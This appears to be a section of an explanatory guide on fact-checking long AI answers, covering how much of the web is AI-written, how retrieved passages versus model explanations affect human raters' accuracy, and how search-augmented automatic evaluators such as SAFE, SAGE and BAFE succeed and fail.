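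The site WKNA49 News had also published the story of Trump's death. Tom's Guide describes the site as an official news channel, but in the passage it quotes, Kennedy recommends being bitten by Vance to gain superpowers, which reads like satire. A rater who saw only the headline next to the Reddit post could mistake the two for independent reports.

A rater can easily check whether a president has died, because newspapers around the world would report it. Most claims in a long answer are covered by far fewer sources. If someone plants a false page about a minor company or a little-known supplement, there may be no better page for the rater to find.

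### How much of the web AI systems have written

Visokay and colleagues made the most careful estimate so far of how much of the web contains AI text. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, ran two AI detectors on them, and corrected for false alarms and missed AI text. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text written or edited by AI. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

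In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used the same archive as Visokay and colleagues and one of the same detectors. They found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages in July 2026, while the comparable figure from Visokay and colleagues is 33%. Much of the gap is probably due to Pew's counting only pages with significant signs and not correcting for detector errors. The gap is large enough to treat both figures as rough. The two studies agree about where AI-written text is rare.

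| Type of web address | Visokay and colleagues, all languages, August 2026 | Bestvater and colleagues, English pages, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% | 9.4% |
| .org | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 5.8% | 0.8% |

These shares are low partly because many web pages are old. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship in over a third. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used a different archive and classified about 35% of newly published English websites as AI-written or AI-assisted by mid-2025. A rater checking a claim about recent events is therefore much more likely to encounter AI text than one checking when a Victorian bridge opened.

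Raters checking obscure topics are also more likely to encounter AI-written text. Visokay and colleagues grouped domains by how well other important sites link to them, and found AI text on 11.6% of pages in the best-linked group and 27.5% in the least-linked group. The least-linked group consists of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, which is where a rater would look for information about the stationmaster.

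These percentages don't measure the chance that a page copies the model's error. If a shop owner used a chatbot to tidy up facts she supplied herself, her page is still effectively independent evidence. Dolezal and colleagues tested whether factual errors were more common in months when more of the new sites were AI-written, and found no significant relationship. With only 33 months of data and one paragraph from each site, they could easily have missed a modest effect, but the result counts against treating every AI-written page as false.

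Wikipedia needs separate treatment because raters and evaluators often use it as a source. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites a 2024 analysis using the detector GPTZero, in which over 5% of newly created English articles appeared to be AI-generated. New articles are a small part of Wikipedia, but raters are more likely to land on one when they look up an obscure person.

I worry more about citations that don't support the sentences they are attached to. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) describes how staff ran Pangram on 3,078 new articles written through their programmes since 2022. It flagged 178, none of them from before ChatGPT, and about half the staff spent a month checking these by hand. Only 7% cited sources that didn't exist. But more than two-thirds contained sentences that cited a real, relevant source which did not include the information, and in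 most of the flagged articles this was true of nearly every cited sentence. Wiki Education did not check unflagged articles in the same way, so the figures don't show how much worse AI-written articles are than student work in general. They are still a good reason for a rater to open the footnote, because a Wikipedia sentence with a reputable citation looks like two sources in agreement, and in these articles the information often came only from a chatbot.

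AI-written text can also enter a source through translation. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that editors restricted several paid contributors after AI translations swapped sources or added unsourced sentences. In March 2026, English Wikipedia banned text from chatbots, with exceptions for assisted translation and minor copyediting.

### Whether search ranks AI-written text higher

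Raters see the top few results, so the share of AI text there matters more than its share of the web. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 neural *retrievers* (software that finds and ranks passages) on 14 datasets, each of which pairs human-written passages with AI-written versions meant to preserve their meaning. They scored the top five results from −1, if all were AI-written, to 1, if all were human-written, giving more weight to higher-ranked results.

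The five retrievers trained on passages that people had marked as relevant to a query all favoured AI text on every dataset. The preference was statistically significant in 61 of these 70 combinations of retriever and dataset. Most of the scores were between 0 and −0.2, so human-written passages still appeared often. The other eight retrievers showed no consistent preference, and one of them, BCE, favoured human text on most datasets.

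To test whether the training examples caused the preference, Huang and colleagues trained three retrievers, which had previously been trained without relevance labels, on a standard labelled collection. All three shifted towards AI text. One, Contriever, went from 0.280 to 0.012 when tested on that same collection. Their explanation is that passages marked as relevant tend to be fluent, with predictable wording, as does AI text, so a retriever can learn to reward fluency in general. But fluency correlated only weakly with the scores of individual passages, at most 0.033 in absolute value, so it can't fully explain the preference.

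Older retrieval methods, which match the words in a query, behave differently, and *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) notes that their preferences vary. Huang and colleagues did not test any commercial search engines, which combine many signals, including links and site reputation. Their findings apply most directly to developers who build their own retrieval system for raters. These developers can run the same comparison on their retriever before rating starts.

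### Defences and what each one costs

A page that went online before chatbots existed can't contain a claim that a chatbot made up. ChatGPT's release is a sensible cut-off, since Visokay and colleagues estimate that the web contained almost no AI text before 2022. The release date of the model under test is a less safe cut-off, because an earlier model may have made the same error and someone may have published it.

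The first problem with relying on a page's age is finding its date. Pew Research Center found a publication date in the code of only 10% to 15% of pages, and a publisher can change a page without changing its date. The Internet Archive's oldest saved copy is better evidence, if there is one. The second problem is that although an old page can't have copied the model's error, the model may have learned the error from the page. If in 2015 a tourist site gave 1887 as the opening year, and the model trained on that site, then the site doesn't independently confirm the model's answer.

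A rater can look for an original document that would exist only if the claim were true, such as the railway's opening announcement for the Forth Bridge or the journal issue for a scientific paper. This is the strongest defence against relying on AI-written text, but also the slowest. Many original documents are behind paywalls or in archives, some take expertise to read, and a minor biographical detail may not have one. To reject the paper attributed to Shannon with confidence, a rater would need a complete list of his publications.

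The rater should ask where a source's facts came from rather than judge it by its writing style. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimates that 89% of open-access biomedical papers at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI help. Rejecting them all would rule out most recent biomedical research, and using a chatbot to polish a paragraph about a trial doesn't change the trial. But publication in a journal doesn't guarantee that a paper's facts are independent of a chatbot. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* describes two articles that passed review with a chatbot's own remarks still in the text, including an apology for lacking patient data. The publisher later marked both articles as removed.

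To trace a claim, the rater follows each page's links until they reach someone who was in a position to know, then counts these origins rather than the pages. In the Bard story, the links lead from the article to the tweet, then to Bard's reply, and then to the joke. If each of those three links takes as long as one of the sentences that Jain and colleagues timed, the trace takes about seven minutes and costs about $6 at $50 an hour. Developers will probably want to reserve tracing for claims that could do real harm. Wiki Education's review shows that a rater must read the linked source, not just confirm that it exists. Tracing fails when pages don't link to anything. When the trail stops at an anonymous page, the rater should treat the claim as having no evidence yet.

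**Lists of allowed sources** are quick and easy to apply, and the low shares of AI text on government and university sites suggest that they would exclude much AI-written text. They also exclude most of the web. The two least-linked groups of domains in the study by Visokay and colleagues hold 70.5% of pages, including the pages of many local organisations that are the best source of information about themselves. A rater limited to well-known sites will mark many true claims as unsupported, as the annotators who used only Wikipedia did.

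A list also needs upkeep and should name particular publications, not whole categories. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025 that detected AI use in roughly 9%, mostly at small local papers. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) gives examples of invented content in articles that a detector flagged. The most heavily linked domains include WordPress.org and Wix, so a domain's popularity can't replace judgement about who is responsible for the facts.

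**AI-text detectors.** A rater needs to know where a fact came from, but a detector estimates who wrote the words. It passes a human-written article that repeats a chatbot's claim and flags a hospital's accurate page that someone edited with AI. Detectors also make errors. Visokay and colleagues evaluated one that caught only about 15% of AI text in languages other than English. They warn against judging authorship from a single flag, and mention the winner of the Caine Prize for African Writing, whose story went under review in October 2026 after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The winner denies using AI.

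Wiki Education uses its detector only as a signal that someone should check the citations, and it allows the text if its author can show that the sources contain the claims. This approach would also suit rating. The tool could mark a flagged page with "look for another source" without changing the verdict.

Sources published before 2022 can't confirm recent events, such as who won an election in 2026 or whether Google changed its search engine last month. For these, the rater has to rely on original documents and on reporters who learned of the event separately, such as two journalists who each name a different witness. A rater checking the supposed Google update needed to look at Google's own announcements. Dozens of pages describing what the update emphasised would have added no evidence if they were all based on the same chatbot's answer.

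## Giving raters retrieved passages or a written explanation

Raters don't have time to search for every claim in a long answer and trace where the pages got their facts, so a developer can run the search in advance and show them the results. The simplest version shows *passages*, short extracts that a retriever ranked as relevant to the claim. To save the rater more time, a language model can read those passages and write an *explanation*, a paragraph that gives a verdict on the claim and the reasons for it. But the explanation is also fluent model text, and it can be wrong in ways the rater won't notice.

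### When the aid is wrong and when it is right

*Over-reliance* means following an aid when it is wrong, and so doing worse than without it. For example, a rater might doubt that the Forth Bridge opened in 1887 but accept the date because an explanation wrongly confirms it. *Under-reliance* means ignoring an aid when it is right, such as when the explanation correctly gives 1890 and the rater sticks with 1887.

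A single accuracy figure can't distinguish a rater who copies an explanation's verdicts from one who questions them. Suppose an explanation gives the correct verdict on 80 of 100 claims. A rater who copies every verdict gets 80 right. A more sceptical rater who rejects 15 of the correct verdicts and 15 of the 20 wrong ones also gets 80 right, despite catching most of the mistakes. Researchers therefore report accuracy separately for the claims the explanation got right and the claims it got wrong.

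Even this split can mislead, because a rater may agree with a wrong aid without being influenced by it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and set out every combination of first verdict, advice and final verdict. The traditional measure counts a rater as over-reliant for ending up with the same wrong answer as the aid, even if the rater already believed it. There are two ways around this. Researchers can compare the rater with a group that had no aid, or they can ask for a verdict before and after showing the aid. The before-and-after method gives two rates:

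- of the claims that the rater first got wrong and the aid got right, the share that the rater corrected;
- of the claims that the rater first got right and the aid got wrong, the share on which the rater held firm.

Researchers need to measure agreement with a long answer claim by claim. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a reader may accept some parts of a model's text and reject others, so a single record of whether the reader agreed with the text means little.

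### Eighty people and two hundred trick claims

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared passages and explanations directly. They recruited 80 people through Prolific and asked each to mark 20 claims as true or false. The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a collection that crowdworkers wrote using Wikipedia and meant to fool other people. The researchers selected 200 claims, half true and half false, that each took at least two Wikipedia sentences to settle. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

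Sixteen people worked in each of five conditions. One group saw only the claims. Another saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a retriever ranked highest, averaging 188 words each. A third read a paragraph in which ChatGPT, working from the same ten passages, judged the claim and explained why. A fourth saw two ChatGPT paragraphs, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The fifth saw both the passages and the single explanation. The instructions discouraged everyone from searching the web.

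The researchers sorted the claims by whether ChatGPT's single explanation reached the right verdict, and applied that split to all five groups.

| What participants saw | Accuracy on all claims | Where the single explanation was right | Where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | about 69% | 73% | 56% |
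| Passages and one explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% |

The two approximate figures weight the right-hand columns by how often ChatGPT was right, which was 78% of the time.

On average, the explanation raised accuracy as much as the passages did, and participants took 1.01 minutes per claim with it, compared with 2.53 with the passages. But when the explanation was wrong, participants who read it were right only 35% of the time (last column), significantly less often than those who had nothing to read. They followed the wrong explanation on the other 65% of these claims. Without any aid, 51% of verdicts on the same claims were wrong, so the explanation itself accounts for about 14 points of the 65%.

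Participants spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have become suspicious. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT. The 35% figure is imprecise because it comes from only about 70 judgements.

### Imperfect retrieval still helped

Retrieved passages raised participants' accuracy by 14 points, even though retrieval was imperfect. The ten paragraphs contained all the sentences needed to settle the claim in 81.5% of cases, and at least one of them in 93.0%. Participants did worse when evidence was missing.

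Most of the gain was on claims that ChatGPT got right, where accuracy rose from 61% to 79%. On claims that ChatGPT got wrong, accuracy rose from 49% to 54%, which could easily be due to chance. Missing evidence explains only part of this difference. ChatGPT correctly judged 80.4% of the claims with complete evidence and 67.6% of the others, so about 32 of its 44 mistakes were on claims that could be settled from the passages. People reading those passages often missed the answer too.

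Ten paragraphs total nearly 1,900 words, which take about eight minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Participants took two and a half minutes, so they were evidently skimming. The interface showed only the top paragraph in full until they clicked, and it highlighted words from the claim. A developer in this position might gain more by pointing raters to the decisive sentence than by retrieving more text.

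The experiment also gave participants no way to label a claim as lacking evidence. One participant, who had both the passages and the explanation, had to judge the false claim that the Bee Gees toured eleven times. The participant found "just a couple" of tours in the passages, and ChatGPT correctly answered that the evidence didn't support eleven, but the participant still marked the claim as true. When people in this group misjudged a claim despite a correct explanation, 38% had misread the evidence and 29% had found too little of it and guessed.

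Asking raters how sure they are won't reliably identify these cases. People with passages were more confident than people with only an explanation, whether their verdicts were right or wrong.

### Arguments for both sides, and explanations beside passages

Showing people arguments for and against a claim, rather than a single explanation, is one way to stop them from copying a verdict. This raised accuracy from 35% to 56% where the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where the single explanation was right. Overall, people given both sides did no better than people given passages.

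Some of ChatGPT's weaker arguments were obviously flawed. To refute the Neptune claim, it argued that proposals for future missions meant that more than one spacecraft had visited, and that having 14 moons contradicted having more than 13. Other arguments were impossible to judge from the text alone. For the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre was third in all-time wins, ChatGPT's supporting paragraph repeated that he was third, while its refuting paragraph put him fifth. Without a passage to consult, a reader could only pick the paragraph that sounded better. Participants most often cited the relative strength of the two sides as the reason for their verdicts.

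Raters who saw both the explanation and the passages took 2.7 minutes per claim and had the highest average in the table. The differences were not statistically significant, so Si and colleagues concluded that the combination offered no benefit over passages alone. The fall from 54% to 43% on claims where the explanation was wrong is worrying for someone looking for errors. It could be noise in such a small sample, but a larger experiment found an effect in the same direction.

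Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions with ready-made chatbot answers, half of them wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither. When the chatbot was wrong, participants still got the question right this often:

| What came with the chatbot's answer | Participants right when the chatbot was wrong |
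|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 17.2% |
| Links to sources | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 23.1% |

Links helped, but adding an explanation removed most of the benefit. Participants clicked a link for only 22% to 28% of the answers with links, so the links may have worked partly by making people more careful.

Both experiments also found that people distrust an explanation that contradicts itself. One of the wrong answers in the study by Kim and colleagues stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million. In the study by Si and colleagues, when people reached the correct verdict despite a wrong explanation, 41% of the time it was because the explanation contradicted itself. Newer models probably contradict themselves less, which would leave raters with fewer such clues.

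### From trick claims to a long answer

Si and colleagues used GPT-3.5, a 2023 model, and took evidence only from Wikipedia. People judged each claim in isolation and couldn't run their own searches, where a poorly worded query can mislead them. Half the claims were false, and all of the claims were meant to deceive. In an answer with 32 true claims and 3 false ones, a rater who is 73% accurate on both kinds would catch about 2 of the false claims and wrongly reject about 9 of the true ones. Ordinary claims are easier to judge than deceptive ones, so real raters should do better.

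A current model would also be right more often than GPT-3.5, which makes explanations look more attractive. Let $p$ be the share of claims that the explaining model judges correctly. With the accuracies from the table, explanations beat passages on average when

$$87p + 35(1-p) > 79p + 54(1-p),$$

which means when $p$ is above about 0.70. Most recent models would probably clear that bar on a typical claim.

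However, the explaining model is likely to do worse on buried errors than on typical claims, because models tend to make the same mistakes. If it overlooks 60% of the buried errors, $p$ is 0.4 for those claims, and raters would catch about 56% of them with explanations and 64% with passages. This estimate assumes that the table's accuracies apply equally to true and false claims, because Si and colleagues did not report the two separately. Even so, a model with excellent average accuracy could still be unreliable on the few claims that matter most.

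More recent work suggests that the problem extends beyond GPT-3.5's trick claims. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants vetted AI-generated answers using the full source document, retrieved passages or a model's explanation. With passages, they did about as well as with the full document and took less time. Explanations were also quick to use, but participants relied on them too much and were less accurate. There was some evidence that long answers made this worse.

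### An experiment in which explanations did no measurable harm

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result in *Show me the evidence*. They showed 208 people eight claims from professional fact-checking sites, each with an AI system's verdict and how certain the system was, as a percentage. Participants could click to open two evidence documents in the same window. The researchers removed the sources' names and told participants to treat the evidence as reasonably reliable.

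The groups differed only in the explanation. One group read an explanation of the verdict that quoted parts of the evidence and described how they related to the claim. Another read an explanation, also based on quotations, of why the system was more or less certain. The control group saw a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage. For each claim, participants had up to five minutes to choose between "Use AI prediction" and "Do more research".

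| Group | Used the AI's verdict when it was right | Used it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |

The differences between groups were not statistically significant. Participants turned down correct advice about 27% of the time, so under-reliance was common as well.

The documents got much more attention than the links in the study by Kim and colleagues. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim and three never opened any. Explanations reduced the share who opened everything from 83% in the control group to 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. Some people had apparently read enough without opening every document, yet they didn't follow wrong advice measurably more often.

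### Why the two results differ

The control groups explain part of the difference. Si and colleagues' control group saw only the claim, while Warren and colleagues' control group saw the AI's verdict, its certainty and the evidence. The 35.5% therefore already includes any over-reliance caused by the bare verdict. The closest match in the earlier experiment is the comparison between passages alone and passages with an explanation. On claims the explanation got wrong, people scored 11 points lower with it than without it, but the drop was not statistically significant.

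The newer experiment may also have been too small to detect a loss of that size. Each group made about 276 judgements on claims where the AI was wrong. Even if every judgement were independent, the 4-point rise with verdict explanations would have a margin of error of about 8 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 12. All of these judgements concerned the same four claims, and a different set might have produced a different result.

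Participants could also choose "Do more research", which didn't require them to find the error. A cautious person can choose this whenever the AI seems unsure. Participants used the AI's verdict 63% of the time when its certainty was high and 47% when it was low. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people had to choose "true" or "false", so they could not avoid the decision this way.

Warren and colleagues favour another explanation, that quoting the evidence made flaws in the AI's reasoning easier to spot. Participants' comments support this. Several described noticing that an explanation didn't match a document, and one wrote, "I could spot errors in the AI's logic." But quotations can't be enough by themselves, since people believed ChatGPT's wrong explanations partly because they quoted the passages. Quotations probably help when the reader can check them in seconds, as with two documents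 in the same window. Warren and colleagues warn that cherry-picked evidence could still be very persuasive, and that readers may be less alert to it when the documents are longer or more complex.

In an early trial of the experiment, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true or false and set no time limit. In the first three sessions, people often concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. The researchers then changed the question and added the time limit to make people focus on the AI. The original version looks like the better design for a developer who wants raters to judge the claim.

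### What to show first

Raters should read retrieved passages in the rating window and give a verdict before they see any explanation. The tool should show only a few short passages and mark the sentences most likely to settle the claim, including any that count against it. After the first verdict, the tool can show an explanation that quotes those passages and let the rater change the verdict. Raees and Papangelis list *cognitive forcing*, which includes making people decide before they see the AI's advice, among the methods that have improved reliance. For claims with reference labels, recording both verdicts would also let the developer measure over-reliance. Neither Si and colleagues nor Warren and colleagues tested this order. The larger comparison of aids by Jain and colleagues is also relevant to the choice.

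Good evidence won't help raters who have no time to use it. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 researchers used a tool that matched each claim in a model's answer to evidence from source documents. They trusted the answers less than when they had ordinary citations, but edited the text in much the same way. Time pressure, a slow system and a complicated interface made the evidence harder to use.

At $50 an hour and the speeds that Si and colleagues measured, checking 35 claims costs about $74 with passages and $29 with explanations. Over 100 claims, explanations save about two and a half hours. With explanations, raters also reach about six more correct verdicts on the 78 claims that the model gets right, and four fewer on the 22 that it gets wrong.

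That trade is worse than it looks, because people who read ChatGPT's explanations were right 74% of the time, while ChatGPT's own verdicts were right 78% of the time. A developer could have used those verdicts without paying raters. Developers pay raters to catch the model's mistakes, and on claims the model got wrong, people who read passages were 19 percentage points more accurate than people who read explanations. Explanations alone make sense for claims on which the developer would accept the model's verdict without a rater.

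## Automatic evaluators that search the web

A developer who is willing to accept a model's verdicts without a rater can use a *search-augmented evaluator*, a language model that splits an answer into claims, searches for evidence and gives a verdict on each claim. It costs far less than a rater and doesn't tire, so it can check all 35 claims in a long answer when a rater has time for only seven. But because the model writes the queries and interprets the results, it can make many of the same mistakes as a hurried rater.

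### From a long answer to a list of verdicts

Many later evaluators build on SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator of 2024. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, SAFE takes these steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own.
3. Drop claims that are irrelevant to the question.
4. Write a search query for the claim.
5. Send the query to Google and keep the short extracts from the top three results.
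6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until there are five sets of results.
7. Decide whether the results support the claim.

Each claim that passes step 3 takes five searches and about eight calls to the model: one to rewrite it, one to judge its relevance, five to write queries and one for the verdict. An answer with 35 such claims takes 175 searches.

Findeis and colleagues print a pair of answers to a question about what architecture inspired the Leaning Tower of Pisa. One answer correctly gives the tower eight storeys, counting the bell chamber, and the other gives it nine. The table shows how an evaluator could plausibly check the false claim, but this run is not from the paper.

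| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Split | The final design included nine storeys, including the chamber for the bells. |
| Make self-contained | The final design of the Leaning Tower of Pisa included nine storeys, including the chamber for the bells. |
| Check relevance | Keep |
| Write a query | How many storeys does the Leaning Tower of Pisa have? |
| Read the results | Several extracts give eight storeys |
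| Give a verdict | Not supported |

A strict relevance check would have removed the error in this run before any search, because the number of storeys has little to do with architectural inspiration. Zhao and colleagues left this step out of their evaluator because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in current models' answers, and because earlier work had found that the filter removed relevant claims. Findeis and colleagues also left it out because they wanted to count every false statement in an answer, even one irrelevant to the question.

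The query is another weak point. A model that sees the claim may search for "Leaning Tower of Pisa nine storeys". Human raters make the same mistake when they paste the claim into a search engine.

### A search tool against a better prompt

The Pisa pair is one of 100 that Findeis and colleagues built to test whether search helps a model choose the more accurate of two long answers. GPT-4o-mini wrote two similar answers to each question, mostly five sentences long and sometimes eight. The researchers then edited one answer by hand, changing one to three facts, such as a name, number or date, and tried to leave the style alone. They also corrected any obvious errors they noticed in the other answer, which is the better one according to the reference label.

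Their search tool follows SAFE's steps, with up to three searches per claim by default. It marks each claim in the two answers with a tick or a cross, and a final call to the model picks the better answer using the marked claims from both. They tried it with two prompts for a GPT-4o judge. The simple prompt asked only which answer was better. The other, ArenaHard, gave longer instructions and had the judge write its own answer before comparing the two it was given.

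| Prompt for the GPT-4o judge | Agreement with the reference label, no search tool | With the search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 63% | 81% |
| ArenaHard | 78% | 80% |

With only 100 pairs, the two-point gain in the second row could easily be chance, but the 18-point gain in the first row is too large to be chance. A developer who tested search only with the simple prompt would conclude that search was essential, even though a better prompt without search worked nearly as well.

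The way the researchers made the errors probably explains this. GPT-4o-mini wrote the original answers from memory, and GPT-4o, a larger model from the same developer, can probably reproduce most of the same facts. If GPT-4o writes its own answer first, it will probably give the tower eight storeys, which makes the error "nine" easy to spot.

A model's own mistakes are harder to catch this way, because a judge prone to the same mistake will repeat it in its own answer, and the two answers will match. The test contains few such mistakes, so it may understate how much search helps with the errors raters see in practice. Findeis and colleagues did not test this explanation.

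They also gave the judge a search tool and a code tool without the surrounding steps, which brought no notable improvement. With the ArenaHard prompt, the judge often failed to return its verdict in the required format. The benefit therefore seems to come from making the model check claims one by one rather than from the ability to search alone. GPT-4o is several generations old, and newer models may need less guidance.

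The automatic judges had to choose a winner, whereas the human annotators could call a tie. Splitting the ties evenly gives the annotators about 72% agreement, compared with 80% or 81% for the judges with search. Neither the main text nor the dataset appendix mentions whether the annotators could search, so this comparison can't show that an evaluator with search beats a person with search.

Findeis and colleagues concede that their method relies on the model to judge the search results and doesn't separately verify the web pages' contents. If the top result for the Leaning Tower of Pisa were a coach company's page listing nine storeys, the method would have no step for checking who ran the site.

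### Searching again for what is missing

*SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025) presents an evaluator that judges short answers to factual questions and, like a human rater, can change its search query when a result is unclear.

SAGE writes its first query from the question alone, as the search procedure for raters also recommends. It summarises the top three results, compares the summary with the answer being checked, and notes what the evidence supports, contradicts or leaves open. These notes guide the next query. After three rounds, the model reads the whole record and gives a verdict of true or false with a reason.

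In one example, the question was when a baseball pitcher last threw a perfect game, and the answer under test was Félix Hernández in 2012. SAGE's first search returned Domingo Germán's perfect game in June 2023. SAGE flagged the answer as apparently outdated, searched for perfect games after 2012, and then rejected the answer.

Badshah and colleagues measured how closely GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on its own answers matched the majority verdict of three graduate researchers. The questions came from AmbigQA, which contains ambiguous questions, and HotpotQA, which contains questions that need facts from more than one source. A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

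| Search by the evaluator | AmbigQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| One search, then an immediate verdict | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| One search, then a summary and notes | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Three rounds of search, summary and notes | 0.91 | 0.70 |

The first search improved performance the most. Without it, the judge tended to accept whatever the answer claimed, even when the same model had shown that it could produce the correct answer. Some later rounds also helped, but performance dipped slightly at two rounds and fell at four, when repetitive or irrelevant results filled the record.

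Zhao and colleagues found a similar problem in SAFE, whose five searches often returned the same extracts. Their own evaluator makes at most one web search per claim and agreed with people more often than SAFE did. But it also consults Wikipedia first, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of searches. Extra searches seem worthwhile when each one looks for something the last one failed to find.

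The search engine also affects the score. Badshah and colleagues used Serper, a service that supplies web search results. When they replaced it with Brave, the three-round score on AmbigQA fell from 0.91 to 0.85, and with Tavily it fell to 0.70. A developer who changes search suppliers should therefore retest the evaluator before comparing new scores with old ones.

An evaluator that gives a single verdict for a whole answer can also approve an answer that contains an error. When asked whether Javier Frana or Sherwood Stewart was born first, a model correctly chose Stewart but gave his birth year as 1957 instead of 1946. SAGE found the mistake but still marked the answer true because the conclusion was right. To catch errors like this in a long answer, a developer would have to run the process on every claim.

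### The cost of checking every claim

Zhao and colleagues compared three evaluators on their 786 human-checked claims from 18 biographies. Their own evaluator, BAFE, first checks a claim against a Wikipedia page and searches Google only if the page doesn't support it. The times apply if the program handles claims one at a time.

| Evaluator | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
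|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore's automatic version | 70.0% | $0.02 | 40 seconds |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7 minutes |

These biographies averaged about 44 claims, so SAFE costs roughly a cent per claim, compared with about $2 for a rater who searches the web. SAGE costs about $0.0043 and takes 26 seconds per short answer, while a judge that doesn't search takes under 2 seconds. Checking 35 claims with SAGE would cost about 15 cents and take about 15 minutes one at a time, or much less time in parallel.

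At these prices, money is rarely a reason to check only some of the claims in an evaluation. Checking answers for training can cost more because the developer may need verdicts on many of them. A million answers would cost $490,000 to check with SAFE and about $67,000 with BAFE.

BAFE's saving comes with a risk that the agreement figure may hide. A claim passes if either Wikipedia or Google seems to support it, which rescues true claims that Wikipedia omits but also gives false claims a second chance. Suppose each check wrongly accepts 5% of false claims, independently of the other. Then

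$$1 - 0.95^2 \approx 0.098,$$

so the two checks together accept almost 10%. Zhao and colleagues report only overall agreement, which doesn't show how many false claims got through.

### True claims that evaluators reject

Evaluators often treat missing evidence as a sign that a claim is false. Findeis and colleagues built a tool that can label a claim only "true" or "false", and they prompt it to judge whether the search results support the claim. A true detail that no page mentions is therefore labelled "false", just as an actual error would be.

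SAGE also lacks a label for missing evidence. One answer said the actor Donnie Yen had won a wushu tournament several times. The search results confirmed that he was in the film in question but didn't mention the tournament, and SAGE wrongly marked the answer false.

SAFE can wrongly reject a claim because it reads only the short extracts in Google's results, not the full pages. It rejected the claim that Antonio Gasalla, an Argentine actor, had appeared in numerous plays, although several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page support it. Some of the extracts carried a note that words such as "career" and "plays" were missing from the page, and Zhao and colleagues think these notes made a mistake more likely.

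In another case, SAFE checked the true claim that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations. Its searches kept returning the same extract, which had "75 wins & 50 nominations" next to the heading for the Academy Awards. SAFE misread this as 50 Academy Award nominations and rejected the claim. The extract was accurate, since 50 was the film's total across all awards, but retrieving it repeatedly added no evidence.

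Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used a version of GPT-4o with web search to label claims from long answers as true, false or unverifiable. It was right 90% of the time when it labelled a claim true, but only about 40% of the time when it chose one of the other labels.

The researchers then checked by hand every claim that the evaluator had labelled false or unverifiable. On answers from one small Llama model, this raised the overall accuracy of the labels from 78% to 91%. If the 90% and 40% figures also apply to that model's answers, the evaluator labelled about 76 of every 100 claims true, with about 8 errors, and the other 24 false or unverifiable, with about 14 errors. The manual check could correct those 14 errors but not the other 8, because nobody reviewed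 the claims labelled true.

A developer who counts the claims an evaluator rejects could greatly underestimate a model's accuracy. A rater who sees only the rejected claims will find that many of them are correct, and will miss the false claims that the evaluator accepted.

### When the search worked and the verdict didn't

Better search wouldn't fix most of the mistakes that Badshah and colleagues found. They examined 100 cases in which SAGE disagreed with people and sorted them by cause. The shares they report add up to only 90%.

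| Main cause of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| The model reasoned badly from accurate evidence | 32% |
| It misunderstood the question and searched for the wrong thing | 23% |
| It found too little evidence | 15% |
| It fell back on its memory and invented a reason | 13% |
| It failed to resolve conflicting evidence | 7% |

In one misunderstanding, the question was about when the Royal Liverpool Hospital first opened, before its redevelopment. The answer gave 2022, when the rebuilt hospital opened. SAGE found the original date, 1978, in its first search, but then searched for the 2022 redevelopment and accepted the wrong answer.

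Conflicting pages account for few of these errors, but most of the questions concern settled facts. Conflicts may cause more errors on current events or disputed subjects. SAGE checks whether sources agree but does not measure their reliability. Badshah and colleagues warn that it cannot discount several sources that agree on a false or outdated claim. An evaluator like this would also count pages copied from a chatbot as independent support.

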